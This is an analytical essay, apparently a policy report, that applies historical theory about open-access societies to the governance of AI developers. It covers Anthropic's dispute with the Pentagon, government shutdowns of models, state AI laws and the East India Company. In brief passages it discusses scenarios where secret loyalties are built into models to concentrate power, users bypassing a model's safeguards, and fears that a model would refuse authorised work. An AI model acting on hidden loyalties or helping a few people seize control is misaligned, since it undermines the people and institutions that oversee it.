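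Amodei's November proposals would meet part of the objection if they became law. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. He also wants to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Such a law would give the decision to people who do not run the work, as 3b requires, and penalties for breaking it would help with 3d.

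For now the answer to 3d is a weak yes at OpenAI, where California can go to court over the promises in its agreement, and weaker still at Anthropic. Anthropic's shareholders can sell and its trustees can replace directors, but neither can easily see how the company uses a model internally. Critics can damage Anthropic's reputation but cannot force it to act. In November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

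### When a leader no longer needs other people

All these penalties work because a developer's leaders still need other people. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove that need. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, she said that anyone who wants to launch a coup, invade a country or run a company the size of Amazon has always needed thousands of others to cooperate. Their ability to refuse limited what a leader could attempt. If AI systems could do the work instead, and their owners could make more copies whenever they had the computing power, a small group could carry out plans that most people would find abhorrent.

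Hadshar describes several routes. The head of an AI company might build secret loyalties into models that a government later comes to rely on. A head of state might put personally loyal AI systems in the military and then cancel elections. In another route, which needs no coup, governments that draw their revenue from the AI sector stop depending on citizens' taxes, strikes lose their force, and elections continue while a few people make the important decisions. Journalists, judges and civil servants might not stop this, because AI could replace them too.

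This weakens the basis of the remedy in *Violence and Social Orders*, which relies on groups without weapons to discipline the group that has them. The unarmed groups can do this because the army needs their money, goods and labour. Similarly, Bates's ruler has a reason to protect merchants only while they produce something he cannot get more cheaply elsewhere. A leader whose models did the work of soldiers, merchants and officials could ignore a refusal from any of them.

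Some sanctions on an AI developer would outlast others. Researchers would lose their leverage first if models took over research. Investors would lose theirs once the company could pay for its own growth. Chip and cloud suppliers would probably keep theirs longer, since copies of a model need hardware to run on. Directors and courts would keep their legal powers only as long as other people, or other AI systems, carried out their orders.

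OpenAI's crisis in 2023 suggests that automation could shift power in either direction. If AI systems had been doing most of the staff's work, the staff's threat to leave would have been much weaker, and the directors who dismissed Altman might have prevailed. Automation would help whoever controls the models against everyone whose power comes from being needed. Legal authority over the models and the ability to enforce it would therefore matter more than they do today.

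One objection is that almost everyone, including most of today's elite, would lose if a handful of people took control, so they would work together to prevent it. Hadshar takes this seriously but gives reasons why they might fail. Events could move too fast, people might not recognise what was happening, other crises could distract them, and the winners could buy off potential opponents. Each reason is plausible, though none makes failure certain. She also said she would not be very worried about extreme concentration if AI stayed at the level it had reached when she spoke.

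Models have improved a great deal since then, but Anthropic still had to reassign more than 100 people to strengthen its safety work, and both companies need outside money and chips. Groups that don't control the models therefore still have leverage, and they are more likely to get binding rules now than after they lose it.

Hadshar is sceptical of putting all AI development into one institution, and prefers an international body that would contract with several competing developers. 3a rewards a single authority within each company, so it does not require a country to have only one developer. But her argument does mean that a yes to 3a counts in a developer's favour only alongside a yes to 3d, because a company with tight command over its models and no outside discipline would be a better instrument for seizing power than a disorganised one.

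Hadshar proposes giving legislatures, courts and investigative journalists access to the best AI systems, so that the executive branch is not alone in having it. This would help with 3d, because a court with its own advanced AI could examine a developer's claims faster and in more depth. The court would still need the power to make the developer obey.

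## Testing the state around the developer

A developer's charter and a court's power over the developer both come from the state. North and colleagues therefore hold that no private organisation can be perpetually lived unless the state is too (p. 152). Even a company that has planned well for its own succession depends on the government to uphold its charter.

### Why a developer cannot pass alone

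A note on page 158 gives a modern example from Mexico, where the banks' charters are in order and the weakness lies in the state. Mexican banks can be corporations with legally perpetual lives, but nationalisation is a constant threat. Even banks owned by powerful people cannot get the courts to establish land rights clear enough to support mortgage lending.

A perpetual state needs several lasting organisations, some of them powerful and outside its direct control, just as a medieval king's promises needed a second lasting body behind them (pp. 163–165). Private and public bodies therefore had to develop together, because the state cannot become perpetual first and then make other organisations permanent.

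A developer could therefore do well on every question about its founders, its future leaders and its models, and still fail because of the government it operates under. Anthropic's trustees may outlast its founders, but they cannot stop a cabinet secretary from shutting off the company's best product. A developer can also affect the government in turn, since taking it to court may help make the government's own rules more reliable.

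In most respects the United States has a perpetually lived state. Each administration pays its predecessors' debts, and courts enforce charters older than any living judge. This does not establish that its treatment of AI developers is equally dependable.

### General rules or separate bargains

The test is whether government applies published general rules to all developers or decides each case according to the developer's relations with officials. An assessor can ask whether a second developer in the same position would get the same result, and whether it could have known that result in advance.

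Governments treated early trading companies case by case. Powerful friends of the English government controlled the Russia Company, which received its charter in 1553. Later companies, including the East India Company, got exclusive privileges and in return gave their governments money and occasionally military support. North and colleagues write that "each charter was considered separately" (p. 168). There were no set requirements that a merchant could meet to found a rival company.

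In a natural state, every large business must also be a political organisation, because it has to serve political ends to keep its privileges (p. 146). In an open access order, a company can mostly attend to its customers, and it becomes politically active when government threatens its interests.

A decision about one company can be impersonal. A driving examiner, for example, judges one person at a time but applies the same rule to everybody. A government buying software also has to choose between suppliers, as any customer does. The test matters most when officials use powers that ordinary customers don't have.

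### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always banned using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the ban.

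In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put a similar clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The order was a published general rule, and a developer that disliked it could decline the work.

The penalties, however, were aimed at one company. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to spying, sabotage or similar dangers, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

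Dario Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, and completed the formal designation on 3 March.

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism without first giving it a fair chance to respond. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could reach into Claude after delivery. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not "trust" a company that had grown hostile in the press. As MeriTalk notes,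 Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work.

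This latest ruling may not be the last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

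A government can reasonably require that its military suppliers be trustworthy, but a rule about trust is impersonal only if suppliers know what conduct would lose that trust. Public criticism of a policy should not count as such conduct. The government's fear is also harder to believe because, just after the ban, the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract with Anthropic, writing that "we are very close here".

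The appeals court's concern has some basis, since developers do train models to refuse requests. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that a commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic then worked to fix the problem. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao spoke of "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. But refusals and opacity are common to every frontier developer's models, so they cannot explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

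The litigation counts in the state's favour. Anthropic, which the president had denounced, won in one court and lost by a single vote in another. Industry associations, 149 former judges and retired senior officers filed briefs supporting the company, as did employees of OpenAI and Google in a personal capacity. Those employees had good reason to help, because a ruling against Anthropic could set a precedent for the government to use against their employers.

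### Whether a supplier may limit military use

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington, argues that a supplier's conditions weaken elected control of the armed forces. AFPI accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to one that becomes embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters cannot remove Anthropic's chief executive as they can a president. If he can decide which lawful orders the army's software will carry out, control of the armed forces is divided, contrary to the third doorstep condition.

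Anthropic's defenders can answer from the same theory, which relies on people without weapons to discipline an army. A contract term is a lawful, non-violent way to do that. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible, so "all lawful uses" could include uses legislators never considered. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports that when Lin first paused the ban in March, she wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about the chain of command.

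Since both sides agree that a company may turn work down, the dispute is about suppliers that the military already depends on. The harder a supplier is to replace, the more power its conditions give it. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, which makes it hard to call Anthropic's terms a veto. But replacing a supplier takes time. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the Pentagon required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, and the appeals court gave weight to the country being in an active military conflict. The veto argument has some force during those months, and it would have much more if only one developer had a model good enough for the job.

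Contract terms are also a fragile protection for the public, because the next chief executive can sell the same model without them. Congress could protect people better by passing a law that limits surveillance and autonomous weapons. The law would bind the Pentagon whoever supplied its software, and it would leave elected officials in charge. Until Congress does this, a supplier's refusal is a legitimate but weak check. The government can preserve elected control by buying from someone else, without cutting the company off from unrelated customers.

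### The June order and the shutdown of Fable 5

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The arrangement was voluntary, and the order expressly created no licensing requirement. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British security think tank RUSI, points out that a classified threshold would determine which models the order covered.

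Anthropic gave officials a preview of Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards, and released it to the public on 9 June. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The government had learned that users could bypass Fable's safeguards. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. On 26 June the government let a limited group of vetted users back into Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models returned on 1 July.

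The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly, since no legislature could have responded to a newly discovered flaw within days. But an emergency power can still have published limits, and before 12 June no public rule specified how serious a flaw had to be to justify a shutdown, how long a shutdown could last or what would end it. The order was also the first use of US export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models, so Anthropic had no earlier case to learn from. HSF Kramer sees it as part of a wider shift towards letters that impose licence requirements on individual exporters. Like the old trading charters, these letters define each company's rights separately.

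Personal negotiation appears to have mattered as well. Insurance Journal reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was one of the main officials in the talks, although the Commerce Department had issued the order. After a G7 meeting that month, Trump said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, according to RUSI. The Pentagon nevertheless kept defending its designation in court. Under a general rule, Anthropic would have had the same status with every official.

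HSF Kramer suggests that businesses facing similar orders may do better by cooperating than by suing. The timing supports this advice, since Anthropic got its models back in 19 days by cooperating, while its lawsuits over the Pentagon designation were nine months old in December. But if every developer follows the advice, judges will have few chances to decide whether the government has the powers it uses. One customer, the legal technology company Legion, did sue over the June order after its Canadian staff lost access.

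In June the administration asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and start with a small group of approved organisations. The restriction lasted two weeks. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, puts the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 and notes that nobody has published the criteria for approval. So a hospital left off the list could not find out which criteria it had failed to meet, and a small research group would not know whom to ask.

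### The unpublished framework and the cryptography request

The testing framework that Trump's order called for was due in early August, but the White House decided to keep it secret. De Mooy accepts that reviewing dangerous models before release is reasonable. Her concern is whether the review works by rules or by discretion, which "rests on relationships". She asks whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could find out:

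1. what brings a model under review;
2. how long a review can last, and what happens when the time runs out;
3. who decides which organisations get access, and by what criteria;
4. how a developer can challenge a decision;
5. what the public will learn, and when.

The 30-day limit partly answers the second question, but the GPT-5.6 episode left it unclear when the 30 days begin and what justifies an extension. The other questions have no public answer. Security doesn't require this much secrecy. For decades, American export rules publicly specified the encryption key length that triggered controls, while officials kept their assessment methods classified.

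Reports in December about cryptography suggested that the government's informal role was larger than the public knew. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, was alarmed, and the administration asked the companies to pause this work. It was unclear whether all of them did.

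Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these to the government, consulted it about what to disclose, and restricted access to the findings. They did not announce a pause or mention a request for one. They also endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Three days later, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency disputed the accounts of a request.

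An outsider therefore cannot be sure what the government asked for or what would have happened to a company that refused. The companies had good reason to keep the weaknesses secret, because publishing them could help attackers. That reason does not apply to disclosing whether the government made a request and on what legal basis.

VandeHei considers the government's approach smart and proactive, but he reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and he compares the NSA's reviews to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the government is already deciding which companies may sell what, much as it would under a licensing system. Approval could become a source of rents, particularly if officials refused one developer what they allowed another. Outsiders can't check for this without knowing which models officials rejected and why.

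### Laws that cover every large developer

California, New York and the European Union have taken a different approach, with published laws that apply to any developer above a certain size.

| | Who it covers | Main duties | Largest penalty | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, with stricter duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents to the state | $1 million per violation | Took effect in January 2026 |
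| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same developers | Similar, with 72 hours to report a safety incident | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for the most capable, normally those above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce serious risks; report incidents; give regulators information | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if higher | Duties began in August 2025, and fines were due to become available in August 2026 |

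A developer can work out before training a model whether these laws will apply, and its chief executive's relations with officials don't affect the answer. SB 53 also requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. They may not make materially false statements about whether they follow their own safety framework, which gives a published promise some legal force. But they can change the framework if they publish the change and their reasons, so SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause.

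The state penalties are small for companies of this size. At the rate of Anthropic's $16.8 billion quarter, a $1 million penalty is about eight minutes of revenue. If Anthropic earned that much every quarter for a year, the European maximum would be roughly $2 billion, which is enough to matter to its board.

Europe also shows that general rules can include strong powers. RUSI contrasts the classified threshold in Trump's order with Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act, which let regulators demand information and evaluate models under published terms. The European Commission can also require a company to withdraw a model, and the company can challenge the decision in court. A shutdown like the one in June would be possible in Europe, but the developer would know the legal grounds and where to appeal.

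General rules have their own weaknesses. De Mooy points out that a developer can keep its training just below a computing threshold, or make a model more capable afterwards with methods that need little computing power. Regulators need some discretion to catch such cases. Governments can also repeal or weaken general rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered too burdensome, so an assessor should confirm that each law is in force and unchanged on the day of the assessment.

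### What each system means for a developer

Under general rules, a developer's legal position stays the same when its chief executive changes. Developers also share an interest in defending a rule that protects them all, as English landowners did once they held identical rights. A new developer doesn't need to know the right official, though it still needs enormous amounts of money and computing power.

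When officials treat companies case by case, an executive's personal ties to them become valuable. Suppose a chief executive persuades officials to lift an order that was costing the company most of its revenue. The directors would hesitate to dismiss him, even for good reason, because his successor might not get the same hearing. Even a company with an excellent charter could come to depend on one person this way, which would weaken its result on the first two conditions.

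Safety promises would weaken too. A developer that needs an official's goodwill may give up a limit on surveillance to get it. Another official might demand stronger safeguards, but these could disappear when that official left office. RUSI warns that without a common standard, each developer has to negotiate "bilaterally and in isolation". A common standard would give a developer firmer grounds for resisting government pressure, though it would not end that pressure.

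On the evidence of 2026, the United States gives developers access to independent courts, and some of its states have general laws. But the federal government made decisions about releasing the most powerful models largely case by case, so the country fails the test on those decisions. This result applies to every American developer, and an assessor should record it separately from the company's own result, as a limit on how far anyone can rely on the company's promises. A developer can still earn some credit by challenging an order that has no clear legal basis, or by publishing how many government requests to delay or restrict a model it received and how many it accepted.

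## How well the conditions have worked on past cases

North, Wallis and Weingast built their theory from a small number of societies, and they knew how each had turned out before they began. The questions about a developer and the separate test of its government both rest on that theory.

### Seven societies on the doorstep

According to North and colleagues, Britain, France, the Dutch and the United States were all close to open access by the end of the Napoleonic Wars (p. 187). All four later achieved it. Athens, republican Rome and the Italian city-states also seem to have reached the doorstep, but they did not go on to open access.

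Nobody drew the seven cases from a list of all societies that met the conditions, so four out of seven is not a success rate. The book also follows only three of the four openings in detail. North and colleagues concede that this leaves out the Dutch and the Swiss, and that critics may find their cases too narrowly European and American (pp. 193–194). They reply that any account of the transition has to fit the first countries that made it.

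Looking mainly at successes is a reasonable way to test whether a condition is necessary, since one country that opened without it would refute the claim. But four successes are a small sample. Suppose that one in five societies that open do so without meeting the conditions. Four opening societies picked at random would still all meet them about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). The four actual cases were also not independent. The United States inherited English law, and Britain and France spent much of the eighteenth century fighting each other.

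One point in the theory's favour is that the three countries the book follows ended up with quite different institutions. Britain's parliament faced few formal checks, France went through eighty years of constitutional upheaval, and American states kept rewriting their own rules. If all three countries met the doorstep conditions, those conditions are a better candidate for the common cause than any particular constitution.

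Failed cases are harder to use as evidence for the conditions. Augustus boasted that at nineteen "at my own expense I raised an army", so control of the military was hardly consolidated. Rome may have met this condition earlier and lost it, which would show that a society can fall back from the doorstep. Or it may never have met the condition, and so never reached the doorstep. The theory is compatible with both readings, so Rome gives it little support.

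The past transitions also required a change in thinking about organisations, which the three conditions don't cover. Around 1790, political thinkers in Britain, France and the United States regarded organised parties and business corporations as a danger to the state, but by 1880 all three countries relied on both. North and colleagues attribute the change to new experience and new ideas about it (p. 192).

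### What the British navy adds

The book's most detailed evidence of how the conditions work together comes from the English navy's food supply. In 1665 the navy owed its chief food supplier, Denis Gauden, nearly £426,000. Gauden bought provisions on his own credit and waited for the government to pay him. His suppliers depended on him in turn, and whoever he paid first had an advantage that no outsider could match. When the navy renewed his contract, it added partners in case he died in office.

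The navy later paid with bills that it redeemed in a set order. A supplier could sell a bill for cash at once, so he no longer needed a friend in the navy to get his money. Several large firms could compete, and the food became cheaper and better. Around 1700 no country could keep a large fleet at sea for much more than a month. During the Seven Years' War a British fleet stayed off the French coast for six months and trapped the French navy, which could no longer supply the army in Canada.

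This is a causal story with steps that a historian could check, but one step is weak. North and colleagues argue that the system needed lasting organisations on both sides, but they say in a note that they do not know who the suppliers were, whether they were formal corporations, or how they were connected to the government (p. 184). The story also ends in a military victory, so it explains how a natural state became stronger but not why it opened.

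### A statistical test on 108 countries

In *Institutional Transformations, Polity and Economic Outcomes*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn (2012) tried to measure the conditions directly. They combined 31 indicators into a score for each condition in 108 countries, with 1 as the average. Denmark had the highest overall score, 1.43, and Mauritania the lowest, 0.51. The paper then compares the scores with democracy, income and several other outcomes.

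| | Examples of indicators | Correlation with democracy | Estimated effect on democracy | Estimated effect on income per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of law for elites | Independent courts; limits on the chief executive; government respect for contracts | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Perpetually lived organisations | Few constitutional changes; old political parties; ease of founding an organisation | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
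| Control of the military | Parliamentary oversight; no officers in top posts; little armed violence | 0.68 | None detected | None detected |

The correlations cannot show what causes what, because democracy may improve the courts as well as the other way round. The estimated effects in the table come from a method that tries to separate the two directions. In its simplest form, let D be a country's score on a condition and Y its level of democracy:

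Y = αD + e

D = βY + v

Here α is the effect of the condition on democracy, β is the effect of democracy on the condition, and e and v stand for everything else. One group of countries gives three useful numbers (the variances of Y and D and their covariance), but there are four unknowns: α, β and the variances of e and v. Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn therefore split 93 of the countries into 57 former European colonies and 36 others. If α and β are the same in both groups but the variances of e and v differ, there are six numbers for six unknowns, and the equations can be solved.

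Rule of law for elites increases democracy (coefficient 0.31), and democracy strengthens rule of law for elites (0.53). The first two conditions also strengthen each other. Control of the military improves when the other two do, but has no detectable effect on them. Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn conclude that the data broadly confirm the framework.

That conclusion seems too generous. The score for perpetually lived organisations includes freedom of association and independent trade unions, and the score for rule of law includes limits on the executive. A country with all of these is already close to being a democracy, so some of the correlation comes from measuring nearly the same thing twice. The indicators also mostly describe how a country treats everybody, but the first condition concerns only its elite.

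Some individual scores also look odd. On control of the military, Mozambique scores 1.21, the United States 1.18 and Israel 0.79. The indicators of ethnic conflict and underground violence probably account for part of Israel's low score, since few people doubt that its government controls its army.

The method assumes that the conditions have the same effect in former colonies as elsewhere, but the theory holds that the same institution can work quite differently in different surroundings. The method also requires the variances to differ between the groups. In a larger version of the model, which added income inequality, they differed clearly for only four of eight variables, which did not include democracy or income. Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn consider this sufficient. When they divided the countries by geography instead, most results held, but the estimated effect of elite rule of law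 switched from reducing inequality to increasing it.

All the outcome data in the model are for 2009, but the theory is about changes within countries over centuries. Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn acknowledge that they had no long time series. Data for a single year can show that rich democracies tend to score well, but not whether any country reached the doorstep and then opened.

The third condition should stay on the checklist despite the weak result for military control, because it is there to catch misuse of dangerous models. The study tested whether military control makes countries richer or more democratic.

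### What the critics dispute

The publisher's page for *Violence and Social Orders*, by North and colleagues, quotes the political scientist Robert Bates calling the book "intriguing, entertaining, irritating, and provocative". But according to Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn, Bates objected in a 2010 review that the book focuses on classifying societies and neglects the forces that change them.

Van Bavel, Ansink and van Besouw (2016) responded to the same complaint in *Understanding the economics of limited access orders* by building a formal model of the choices armed leaders face. Each leader can join the dominant coalition or operate alone as a warlord. Coalition members tax lightly enough that people keep producing, while a warlord takes everything he can. Leaders switch sides until both options are equally profitable.

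In this model, when investment becomes more productive, the coalition cuts taxes to encourage it. Output grows, but this gives warlords more to seize, so some members leave the coalition, which weakens the bargain that keeps the peace. Van Bavel and colleagues say the book simply assumes that powerful people prefer to belong to a coalition.

The model has limits that help the book's defenders. It treats all armed leaders as equally strong, while the original theory is largely about what happens when they are not. It is also consistent with the book's own remedy, since a coalition that cooperates better can keep taxes low without losing control. Still, the point about incentives applies to companies. The closest equivalent to a warlord at an AI developer is a senior researcher who leaves to found a rival. Leaving becomes more lucrative as the money in AI grows, so an assessor should not assume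 that rising profits will keep insiders from leaving.

Van Bavel and colleagues also dispute the order of events in the book, where lasting organisations come from the elite and need the state's support. From the eleventh century, craftsmen, merchants and farmers in western Europe founded thousands of guilds and self-governing towns. The towns wrote laws, judged disputes and, from the thirteenth century, sold annuities that promised payments for ever. Buyers evidently expected the towns to outlast their current leaders. In 1302 Flemish militias of guildsmen, townsmen and villagers even defeated an army with 2,500 of the French king's knights.

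If this is right, organisations can acquire something close to perpetual life without a perpetual state behind them. North and colleagues could answer that most of the towns lost it. Kings with bigger armies overpowered many of them between the fifteenth and eighteenth centuries, and rulers absorbed the leaders of others into the elite. Some towns also became oppressors themselves, as Florence did towards the surrounding countryside. The criticism weakens the book's chronology more than its claim that lasting organisations need protection. It also gives an assessor a reason to look for bodies that staff or users have set up with their own money and rules, which someone using a checklist built around founders and directors could easily miss.

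Other critics propose a different route. *Transitions to Open Access Orders and Polycentricity* (2015) would replace the bargain among elites with the kind of gradual process that Austrian school economists study. According to Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn, Nicolas Meisel and Jacques Ould Aoudia found that several Asian countries grew rich before making much progress on the conditions, under strong governments that coordinated the economy. Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn reply that no government could have done this without some rule of law among its elites. They may be right, but their reply comes close to treating success as proof that the condition was met.

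The most serious charge against the conditions is that they describe successful societies without explaining them. This charge can be partly answered. A historian can find out whether courts bound the nobility, or whether a new king paid the old king's debts, without knowing what happened a century later. And if Athens met the conditions but never became an open access order, then meeting them is not the same as becoming one. But the people who judged that Athens, Rome and Britain met the conditions knew what happened later, and nobody has had historians score a large set of societies without that knowledge. Until somebody does, the conditions are more useful for drawing attention to a weakness than for predicting what will follow from it.

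### A company with an army

Country cases are also little evidence of how well the checklist works on a company. The English East India Company is a useful test because it had shareholders, directors and a charter, and also an army. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia. After its victory at Plassey in 1757 it became the real power in Bengal, and from 1765 it collected the province's taxes.

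The Company would have done fairly well on rule of law for elites. Each shareholder with at least £500 of stock had one vote, however much he owned, and the shareholders elected 24 directors every year. Rich men got round the limit by lending stock to friends in £500 parcels. In 1763 Robert Clive, the victor of Plassey, put about £100,000 into this, enough for 200 votes, in a failed attempt to defeat the leading director, Laurence Sulivan. The directors then stopped Clive's income of about £27,000 a year from land in Bengal, and he went to court.

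The most powerful man in the Company lost a vote, and the result held until the next year. The shareholders then wanted him back in India to deal with a war, and they restored his income as part of the bargain. As at OpenAI in 2023, people who needed a particular man reversed a decision against him.

The Company would have done even better on the perpetual life condition. It depended on no founder, its debts outlasted the directors who incurred them, and no single shareholder could have dissolved it. It also needed another lasting body, Parliament, to renew its privileges, which ran for fixed terms. The later renewals came every twenty years from 1793 to 1853.

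The East India Company failed on control of force. A charter of 1661 let it make war and peace with non-Christian rulers. It had a few thousand soldiers in the 1750s and, by various estimates, about 150,000 to 260,000 in the first years of the nineteenth century. These soldiers were split among separate armies in Bengal, Madras and Bombay. Letters from London took around six months to reach India, so officials there usually decided for themselves when to fight. The same officials traded, collected taxes and paid the troops. Nobody in Bengal could vote for a director or dismiss a governor.

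The first two conditions did not protect the people of Bengal. Famine struck the province in 1769 and 1770, killing at least a million people and, by older estimates, up to ten million. The East India Company went on collecting taxes. Its shareholders had real rights and used them to ask for more money, and in 1771 the Company raised its dividend to 12.5 percent.

### Who made the Company answer

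Parliament eventually got its chance to intervene when the East India Company ran out of cash and its directors had to ask the government for a loan in 1772. In 1773 Parliament lent £1.4 million, capped the dividend until the Company repaid the loan, and passed the Regulating Act. The Act named a governor-general, Warren Hastings, and a council of four who could outvote him. It sent royal judges to Calcutta and made the directors show ministers their correspondence about revenue and war. It also doubled the stock needed for a vote, which made it harder to create extra votes by splitting up holdings.

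The new checks were fragile. Three of the councillors outvoted Hastings for about two years, until one of them died in 1776 and Hastings's casting vote gave him control. In 1782 the House of Commons called for his recall and the directors agreed, but the shareholders refused. An assessor in 1782 would have had to answer no to question 1d, on whether a rule has gone against the most powerful person and held.

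William Pitt's India Act of 1784 dealt with this by creating a Board of Control of ministers and other royal advisers. The Board could read and change the directors' orders on government, war and revenue, and shareholders could no longer overturn decisions it had approved. The directors kept control of trade and most appointments. This is close to the division that question 3b is meant to identify, since people who did not run the Company now had the last word on its use of force.

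Even then, London had only loose control. The Act declared that schemes of conquest were against the nation's wishes, honour and policy. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798, conquered large parts of India anyway before London recalled him in 1805.

Punishment for past conduct came even more slowly. The Commons impeached Hastings in 1787, two years after he had left India, on charges that included extortion and cruelty to Indian rulers. His trial before the House of Lords opened in 1788 and ended in 1795 with an acquittal on every charge. The charges may have been wrong or overstated, so the acquittal does not prove that the process failed. The trial showed that a governor might have to defend in London what he had done in India, and its cost nearly ruined Hastings. But an official deciding whether to start a war could reasonably have expected to profit long before any punishment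 came.

| Year | What changed | Years after Plassey |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Parliament named the governor-general and council | 16 |
| 1784 | The Board of Control could overrule the directors on war and revenue | 27 |
| 1813 | Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India | 56 |
| 1833 | The Company had to give up trading | 76 |
| 1858 | The Crown took over its territory and its armies | 101 |

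The East India Company gave up control of its armies last, after a rebellion that began in 1857 among its own soldiers in Bengal. By then it had already lost its trade and most of its independence.

Parliament was not a neutral overseer, because many of its members owned Company stock and, from 1767, the government took £400,000 a year from the Company. Parliament had power over the Company because it controlled things the Company needed, mainly money in 1773 and permission to continue at each charter renewal. A company that could fund itself under a permanent charter might have escaped Parliament's control for longer. The transfer of rule to the Crown in 1858 did not make the government accountable to Indians, who still could not vote out their rulers.

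The Company is also a problem for the theory. North and colleagues count Britain among the countries that had consolidated control of their armed forces by 1800, but in that year the Company's army may have been larger than the king's. A defender could reply that the Board of Control gave the government enough control over the Company, or that only forces able to threaten the elite at home should count. Both replies are reasonable, but neither is part of the book's definition of consolidated control.

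### How far one company can guide a judgement

The East India Company is a famous disaster, and a case picked for that reason can't show how often companies that fail the third condition do serious harm. A fairer test would score a group of chartered companies, using only what was known early in their histories. The group could include the Dutch East India Company, which also had an army, and the Hudson's Bay Company, which governed a vast territory in North America without a comparable army. If the companies with armies did no worse than the others, the third condition would deserve less weight.

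The Company also differed from an AI developer in ways that matter, some of which make a developer easier to oversee and some harder. Ministers today can reach a chief executive in minutes, and a developer has no province to tax. But Parliament had decades to catch up with the Company, while developers release new models within months. The 27-year delay before effective oversight was bad for Bengal, and the same delay today would span many generations of models.

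The East India Company's case alone shows that good answers on the first two conditions cannot make up for a bad answer on the third. The Company had voting shareholders, elected directors, working courts in London and a corporate life that no individual could end, but for decades nobody outside it could control what its armies did. An assessor who averaged the three conditions in 1770 would still have given it a respectable mark.

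## Scoring three developers

A scoring system for AI developers must not average scores in a way that would have given the East India Company a respectable mark. It must also distinguish rules that people have used from rules that have only been written down.

### A scale based on use

Each of the twelve questions can get a score from 0 to 3:

- 0: The rule or body is absent.
- 1: It exists in writing.
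- 2: Someone has used it once against the interest of the person it binds, and the result held.
- 3: People have used it repeatedly, including after a change of leader.

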